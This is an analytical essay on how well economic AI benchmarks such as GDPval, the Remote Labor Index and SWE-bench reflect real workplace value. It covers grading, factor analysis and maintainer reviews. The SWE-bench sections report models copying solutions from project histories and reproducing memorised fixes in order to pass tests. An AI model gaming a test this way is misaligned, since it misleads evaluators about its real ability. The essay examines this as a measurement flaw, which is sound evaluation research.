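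Appearance can also sway graders. In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 came top with 47.6% and excelled at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents for formatting errors and similar faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Presentation matters because a client may not read a report with black squares scattered over its pages. But a wrong total in a spreadsheet does more harm than an unattractive font, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how graders try to judge work as a paying customer would. Two GDPval graders who compare the same pair of documents agree only 71% of the time. In a newer test, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) rates presentation separately from analysis and from factual criteria, which makes it easier to see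 what earned a high score.

The RLI's graders agreed more often, 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work was bad at that point, and two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The developers' own checks are more reassuring. They reviewed every project that graders had accepted, and two of them re-examined 50 comparisons and found no successes that the graders had missed.

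### Time limits, tools and later scores

Some features of the tests lowered scores. In the first RLI runs, AI agents had a default limit of one hour per project and little of the relevant software. One set-up ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work. Another steered agents towards a particular video generator that had trouble rendering text, which affected every model. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates ability too. Its agents have to manage 79 tools, many of which just wrap ordinary Python programs that a model could probably use better directly.

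These handicaps do not account for most of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the RLI team lengthened the time limit and installed more software.

By July 2026 the team was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a second AI agent to criticise the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the top score as 16.1%.) A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months is fast, but the models and the set-up improved together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models. The sample is also small. Fable 5's score represents 38 of 240 projects, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11% to 20%.

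Success also became more expensive. In the first RLI runs, an attempt cost $2.34 on average. In July the spending cap was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If a client spent $100 on each attempt and 15.8% of attempts succeeded, each accepted project would cost about $633 in AI fees, roughly the average price of the human work. A client who knew in advance which projects suited AI would pay much less per accepted project.

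OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GDPval win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Their more expensive Pro versions scored 82.3% and 82.0%. With 220 graded tasks, the standard error of each score is about 2.4 points, so the test can no longer separate these models. The highest achievable score is unclear, because some human documents leave little room for improvement and graders' tastes differ. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

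Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. An AI judge compares two models' work at a time and picks the winner, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, reports that a revision in June 2026 placed human experts at about 1000. Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 1866, but it re-anchored the scale in September, so the human experts' rating may have changed. If that rating is still about 1000, the model's 866-point lead means odds of about 146 to 1 in its favor on the usual Elo scale.

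An AI judge's margins can also be misleading. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older models, for which it matched the human acceptance rate of about 3%. On newer models it accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.3%. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.90). One floor-plan project shows how a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would notice. A forecaster can therefore use AI-judged ratings to tell which model is better, but not to estimate how much work a model can do.

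Trend lines for APEX-Agents need similar care. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used a June 2026 version of the software and each model's default reasoning effort, while the public leaderboard uses the newest version and maximum effort, so the paper's absolute scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. Mercor has also published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and reference answers, which may leak into training data. By contrast, the RLI team keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

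### Does longer or dearer work defeat AI?

If AI mastered short, cheap tasks first and then moved steadily up to long, expensive ones, forecasters could track its progress on a single scale.

Most of the evidence on price suggests that AI does not succeed mainly on cheap jobs. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), contains more than 1,400 Upwork software jobs worth $1 million in total, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some tasks the AI writes code, and in others it acts as a manager and chooses between freelancers' proposals. On the public portion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, succeeded on 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks. It earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or 41.5% of the money. If it had succeeded mainly on cheap jobs, its share of the money would have been well below its share of the tasks.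 On the RLI, by contrast, the first leading agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, though that comparison rests on six projects.

The price a client pays for a job depends on its urgency, the client's budget and the number of freelancers who can do the work. These factors have little to do with how hard the job is for a language model, so forecasters should not assume that AI will take over low-paid tasks before well-paid ones.

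The evidence on whether AI does worse on longer tasks is mixed. On GDPval, models' win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as the time a person needed for the work increased. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

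Mertens and colleagues (2026) studied the question on a much larger scale in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the O*NET catalogue and over 17,000 judgements of AI output from people who work in the relevant occupations. They compared two possible patterns of progress: a "crashing wave", in which AI suddenly masters one narrow group of tasks after another, and a "rising tide", in which it improves gradually on nearly all tasks. The results looked like a rising tide, with success rates declining only gently as tasks got longer. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, models would reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029.

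That forecast uses a low standard, since "success" means work that is just good enough to use. It also covers only tasks that a model can do through text, and the trend spans little more than a year. But unlike the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI, the study's tasks come from across the labour market, so its average is more informative than one over three professions or one freelance platform.

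### How much of the economy the tests cover

In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford tried to measure how much computer-based work agent benchmarks cover. They used a language model to match more than 10,000 examples from 43 benchmarks to a list of 5,806 computer-based work activities derived from O*NET. GDPval covered 47.8% of the activities, more than any other benchmark, and adding the other 42 raised the total to only 56.5%.

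The examples were also heavily skewed towards computer and mathematical occupations, which matched 8,622 examples, while management matched only 676. Yet the US has about twice as many managers as computer and mathematical workers, and their total pay is more than twice as high ($1,326 billion a year against $564 billion).

Even 56.5% is generous for forecasting, because the list contains only computer-based activities and so omits work like nursing a patient or repairing a roof. An activity can also count as covered when a few examples match it, whether or not AI does them well. The result also depends on how finely one divides work. By OpenAI's count, the public GDPval tasks touch 26 of 41 broad work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (14%).

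*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues against aiming for broad coverage, because it expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay off most. Its benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. The design is sensible for predicting AI companies' revenue but less useful for predicting national productivity, which also depends on the omitted sectors.

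### Delegation or replacement

Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on these tests would not mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers now do.

Patwardhan and colleagues' analysis of time savings supports the part about checking. Suppose an expert asks a model for a document, reviews it, and does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

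T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed for review, w is the share of outputs that are good enough and H is the time a person needs to do the task alone. On the public GDPval tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times faster than a person. But with w at 39%, the expected time was 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, whose work was good enough just 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without any AI.

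At GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.3. Even a model whose work was always good enough would give only 3.6, because reviewing it would still take 109 minutes. Experts would probably get quicker at reviewing with practice, and firms already review human work, so the true gain could be larger. It could also be smaller, since the formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that reviewers miss. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losing documents, they rated about 3% of them (roughly 2% of all its documents) as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

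Skipping the review would also be risky because an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of APEX-Agents tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% on all eight.

Delegation can still eliminate jobs. If a firm's ten consultants spend 47% of their time on core activities and AI makes all of that work 2.3 times faster, the same workload needs 0.53 + 0.47/2.3, or about 73%, of the original hours. The firm could then manage with seven or eight consultants, even though AI has not taken over anyone's whole job. This estimate of the saving is optimistic, because core activities include meeting customers. Whether the firm dismisses people or takes on more projects depends on demand for its services, which no benchmark measures.

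The conclusion is also weaker for freelancers than for employees. A freelance illustrator sells finished pictures, and the RLI tests whether a client would accept the AI's picture instead. If clients would accept the AI's work on nearly all such projects, many would have little reason to hire the illustrator, although somebody would still have to write the brief and check the result. The RLI's developers go further, arguing that an AI able to do all current remote work, without merely overfitting to the test, would probably have general abilities much like a person's and could learn new jobs as they arose. They also admit that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at kinds of work the test excludes, such as tutoring and project management.

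Brand and Burnham have good reason to say that high scores would not show that AI can replace whole jobs, because the tests leave out so much of what employees do. They also expect people to keep doing the omitted work, but the scores do not show that AI will fail at it. Hong's trial at Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard for employees, supports their expectation for now.

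## Do the economic tests measure anything the exams do not?

Tests built from paid work cost far more to make than exams. Wan and colleagues estimate that reviewing GDPval's tasks took more than $500,000 worth of professionals' time, not counting the time spent writing them. If the models that do best on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam always do best on GDPval too, then all these tests measure one general ability, and the expensive economic tests add hardly any information to the exam results.

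Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. In its benchmark database, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the same pattern for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, as Charles Spearman showed in 1904. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, which researchers now apply to AI models.

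### Factor analysis with four models and four tests

Suppose four models take two exams and do two kinds of office work, with these scores:

| Model | Science exam | Law exam | Spreadsheets | Client reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 36 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| B | 48 | 42 | 58 | 52 | 50 |
| C | 62 | 68 | 72 | 78 | 70 |
| D | 96 | 94 | 86 | 84 | 90 |

A model's average is enough to predict each of its scores to within eight points. Differences in the average account for about 94% of the variation in the table. Subtracting the average from each score leaves a smaller pattern in which B and C do better at office work than at exams, and A and D do the reverse. This pattern accounts for about 5% of the variation, and the last 1% is specific to individual tests.

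Factor analysis looks for such patterns in larger tables. It treats a model's score on test j as

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + ε_j

The f's are hidden quantities called factors, and each model has its own value for each one. A loading, λ, is the weight of a factor in a particular test. The last term, ε, covers whatever affects that test alone, such as an odd answer format. The common variance is the variation that the factors account for. If economic tests measured a distinct ability, they would load strongly on a factor that hardly affects the exams.

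A common factor need not be an ability, though. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, if model A dates from 2023 and model D from 2026, D may lead on every test because its developers had three more years to work on each skill. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate highly for this reason.

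Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined a related influence, model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences in that factor. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

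Kearns goes further and calls the general factor a proxy for size, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Kearns included size in the analysis and also rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But rescaling alone produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so adding size cannot explain the change.

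### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A capability index relies on the general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which forecasters use to project progress over many years, combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder. Epoch can then place a newer model on the common scale even if it has been tested only on the harder benchmark.

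Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores alone, without using release dates or model sizes. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

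WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 145 should score 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%. If a model scores 59% on WeirdML but 48% on ARC-AGI, the first result implies an ECI of 150 and the second implies 145. The index assigns a value in between and treats the disagreement as noise, even if the model really is better at machine learning than at puzzles.

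The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but any other two numbers would fit the scores equally well. The gap therefore does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and a ten-point rise does not necessarily add the same amount of useful work everywhere on the scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. The index's predictions are good on average, but some of the errors are systematic. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

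Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the general dimension explains about half the variation in benchmark scores, and looks for a pattern in the rest. It finds a second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, that combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that rank highest on this second dimension are all versions of Claude.

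The post offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The difference matters a lot to forecasters because, in the contingent world, higher exam scores would not mean better performance on kinds of work that developers have neglected, and only a test of that work would reveal the gap. The post treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

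### Zhu's test of twelve benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) directly examines whether economic tests measure anything the exams do not. It uses data from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 421 had enough scores to include. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks.

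Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which agents use a computer's command line; τ³-Banking, which simulates banking workflows; and τ²-Bench, in which agents use tools while talking to a simulated customer. The other eight include GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and tests of scientific coding and physics.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, with a threshold for each:

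| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the date trend shrinks it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic tests form their own factor | All four load mainly on one retained factor, at 0.40 or more | Only one general factor retained | No |
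| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Gain is clearly above zero, and most of the four tests improve | Gain of 0.037 | Yes, with linear methods |

File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu deposited the plan only afterwards, so the records are weaker evidence than a public registration, but the paper does report its failures and its departures from the plan.

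It matters little that the fall narrowly missed the 15-point threshold. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the fall was 24.1 points with only one configuration per model. Zhu also discloses that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns.

Zhu compared the real scores with same-sized tables of random numbers and kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than its counterpart did in 95% of the random tables. Only one factor passed, both before and after Zhu removed the date trend, so the economic tests had no factor of their own.

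Zhu extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration. All four economic tests loaded mainly on the same factor, at 0.50 or higher. But so did two tests outside the group, Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and AA-Omniscience (0.69), which tests broad knowledge and penalises invented answers. This makes "economic" a doubtful name for the factor.

In the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. Their simple average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 80.8%. The gain of 0.037 in the table is the corresponding fall in squared error, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain.

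These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that adds up weighted inputs. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain. Two methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether a value is above a cut-off, gave the opposite result, with three factors raising the error by 0.18 and 0.23. Zhu gives the linear result more weight because the tree methods predicted worse overall. That is reasonable with so few models, but the plan had not named a method, and the finding is fragile because it reverses with the choice of method.

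The gain isn't specific to economic tests either, since the three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic tests were still among the eleven predictors. Zhu did not hide all four together, which would have shown how well exams and other general tests predict economic scores.

### How the two methods can give opposite answers

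Searching for a separate factor is a structural test, and it is much harder to pass than the predictive test of forecasting hidden scores. If each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation, the first dimension in Zhu's original scores accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units and the second for 0.91. The second dimension fails the test because it falls below 1.57, the threshold derived from random data.

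Yet the first dimension leaves only 2.47 units for the other eleven, an average of 0.22 each. The second dimension is four times that average and still falls far short of the bar. It would fail even with data on unlimited models, because the bar would drop only to about 1. A rule like this can easily miss a small but real factor when another is very large.

To pass a predictive test, extra information only has to reduce the error reliably. In the toy table, the contrast between exams and office work is 0.19 units out of four, which would fail the structural test. But someone who guessed model C's score on client reports by averaging its other three scores would get 67, when the actual score is 78. Noticing that C does better on spreadsheets than on exams would improve the guess.

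Both methods also ignore how high the scores are, because Zhu rescaled every benchmark to the same mean and spread. Such rescaling would erase the gap between the best scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, which a forecaster needs to judge how much work AI can do. An economic test can therefore be worth running even if it would rank the models in the same order as an exam. Zhu's data could not show this, because the leaderboard reports GDPval as an Elo rating, which has no natural ceiling, and APEX-Agents had too few scores to include.

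### Predicting GDPval occupation by occupation

Wan and colleagues asked whether a test made for an occupation predicts GDPval results better than a general test. Their tests covered 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with at least 50 tasks for each. One language model, playing a worker, wrote each task as a request, and another checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. Ten models then answered them, and an AI judge compared each answer with a reference model's.

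The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's rankings for the same occupations. In most comparisons they predicted GDPval's rankings at least as well as general benchmarks did, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and showing that one correlation is higher than another takes much more data. Wan and colleagues also compared their tests with individual general benchmarks, whereas Zhu used the average of a set, which is probably harder to beat.

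Some of their other results suggest that one ability dominates at work too. They built 143 tests of different work activities from real chatbot requests, and the models ranked in much the same order on most of them. One model had a clear lead in 37 of the tests, and in 35 of those it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That could reflect general ability, or the judge may have liked its style of answer.

### Outcomes outside the benchmarks

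Zhu, Kearns, and Wan and colleagues in this part of their study all use benchmark scores to predict or explain other benchmark scores, so these results can't show whether a model with a higher score does more useful work. For example, if GDPval's graders reward attractive formatting, a method that perfectly predicts GDPval scores will also predict the extra points for formatting.

Insurers could test this by assigning real claims at random to AI models released at about the same time, hiding from adjusters which model had drafted each report, and recording acceptances, minutes spent and later errors. Researchers could then check whether economic benchmarks predicted these results better than the ECI or an average of exam scores. Zhu similarly requires realistic professional tasks with tools and interaction, assessed independently of the benchmarks, and a check on the accuracy of any automated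 grader.

If an economic score improved the predictions by only as much as the extra factors did in Zhu's study, such a trial would probably need about forty models to detect the gain, based on a standard power calculation. No single firm is likely to try that many, so firms would have to pool their records.

Labour statistics could provide another outcome to check the tests against. Wan and colleagues call for research on how well their measures predict employment, wages and productivity, and their method can produce a test for every occupation in the O*NET catalogue. Researchers could check whether output per hour later rises most in the occupations where scores rose fastest. This would take years, and differences in how quickly occupations adopt AI would complicate the comparison.

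Usage data are available sooner. Wan and colleagues' simulation predicted time savings of at least 25% for 73.3% of the tasks for which people already use Claude to a measurable extent, compared with roughly two fifths of all tasks. The simulation therefore predicts to some extent where people use AI, but usage data do not measure how much time people save or whether they produce more.

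## Coding: tests passed, code accepted and time saved

Researchers have come closer to checking benchmark scores against workplace outcomes in software development than in any other field. They have run automated tests on AI-written code, asked the people who run software projects whether they would accept it, and timed programmers with and without AI tools. The results often conflict, sometimes for the same piece of code.

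### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench Verified was long the usual test of how well AI agents program. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers discuss code and store each project's code and history in a repository. People report faults as issues, and programmers open pull requests to propose code changes, called patches. The project's maintainers review each pull request and decide whether to merge the patch into the official code.

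The benchmark consists of 500 issues that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. In an example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the login function of Django, a framework for building websites, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The AI agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It looks for the relevant files, edits them and submits a patch. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, which the agent never sees:

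- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. For the Django issue, such a test might check that a login without a username triggers no database query.
- Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass. They check that the patch has not broken anything else, such as ordinary logins.

The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. The human programmer solved the Django issue with two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing.

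Most of the issues are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers who checked the benchmark thought 39% of the fixes would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. They thought only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the fixes rated under 15 minutes needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the issues come from Django, and 87% are bug fixes, whereas programmers also design new features and reorganise old code. Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself. That ability is useful but much narrower than software engineering.

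Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of the issues with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. By August 2025 the leading models scored 70% to 75%, and over the six months to February 2026 the best score rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Scaffolds were improving too, so it is hard to tell how much of the early rise came from the models themselves. When Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and the main chart on its *SWE-bench Verified* page now leaves out the older runs.

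### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the slowdown in progress came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each issue. They found that 59.4% of the issues had faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

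The most common problem, found in 35.5% of the audited issues, was that the tests required one particular implementation. In one case the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue did not mention. For example, one patch to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

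The 59.4% covers only the issues OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 issues, or 16% of the 500. If all of these were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced it. On a benchmark of 500 issues, 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

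OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each issue for up to 15 turns. For some issues, all three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an issue's identification number. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

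OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If 30% are broken, about 512 tasks are sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing 587, so the best model must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks.

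Weak tests could explain many of those passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often named tests that let incomplete fixes through as the main fault. Copying could explain some passes too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A forecaster who projected the eight-month rise forward would have been extending a mixture of better programming, weak tests and copied answers, in unknown proportions.

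### Would the maintainers merge it?

Even sound tests check only what a program does. Maintainers also have to read the code, and someone will have to change it later. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would satisfy maintainers.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI patches. They worked on GitHub, much as they would with any other pull request, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

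Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also slipped in 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of the human one. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted score is

34% / 68% = 50%

A model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

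The adjustment is sensible, but 47 patches are too few to estimate the baseline precisely. Sampling error alone means the baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The same 34% would become 62% with the lower baseline and 42% with the higher one. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects.

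After the adjustment, the share of issues for which maintainers would merge the AI's patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Fussiness over small flaws is unlikely to explain the gap, because adjusted scores were still about half of the automatic ones when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

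Some patches were rejected for code quality, because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults, such as breaking something elsewhere in the project or failing to solve the issue, even though they had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

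METR also tested whether the gap was growing, and found that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. A difference that large would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating the benchmark, but its standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow. METR considers this weak evidence, and it is too weak to support a forecast of how the gap will change.

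The study judged only the agents' first drafts, which put them at an important disadvantage because human contributors normally get comments and try again. If a maintainer asks for a patch to follow the project's naming conventions, an acceptable version may arrive ten minutes later. METR says that it did not find a limit on what the agents can do, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the problems.

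METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this, because it found many tests that fail correct code. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had failed a patch that a maintainer would accept, but with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. The automatic grader therefore sometimes fails acceptable patches and sometimes passes unacceptable ones, though the second mistake was clearly more common in METR's sample.

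The choice of grader matters even more for METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged the work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

### Eighteen harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison of this kind, using 18 larger tasks from two big JavaScript and Python projects. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human patches changed more than 500 lines each, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters.

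Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a basic scaffold, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but none of those four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults and one had a fault in its core function.

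The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a patch up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is a third of the 1.3 hours the work takes a person. A patch that nobody would merge can therefore still save time, unless the developer uses up the saving writing instructions, waiting and working out what the AI has done.

These estimates are rough. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects are large and old, with unusually strict standards. A start-up that needs a prototype quickly may not care about missing documentation.

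### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

Timing people is a better way to find out whether AI saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

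Each developer listed real issues they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The issues were then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on reviewers' comments. They were paid $150 an hour.

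In one issue, a program for dividing text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The developer was assigned by coin toss to work without AI, and the repair took 24 minutes.

The trial's main measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

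Across 246 issues, developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted average times differed by 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to look slightly harder from the start, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

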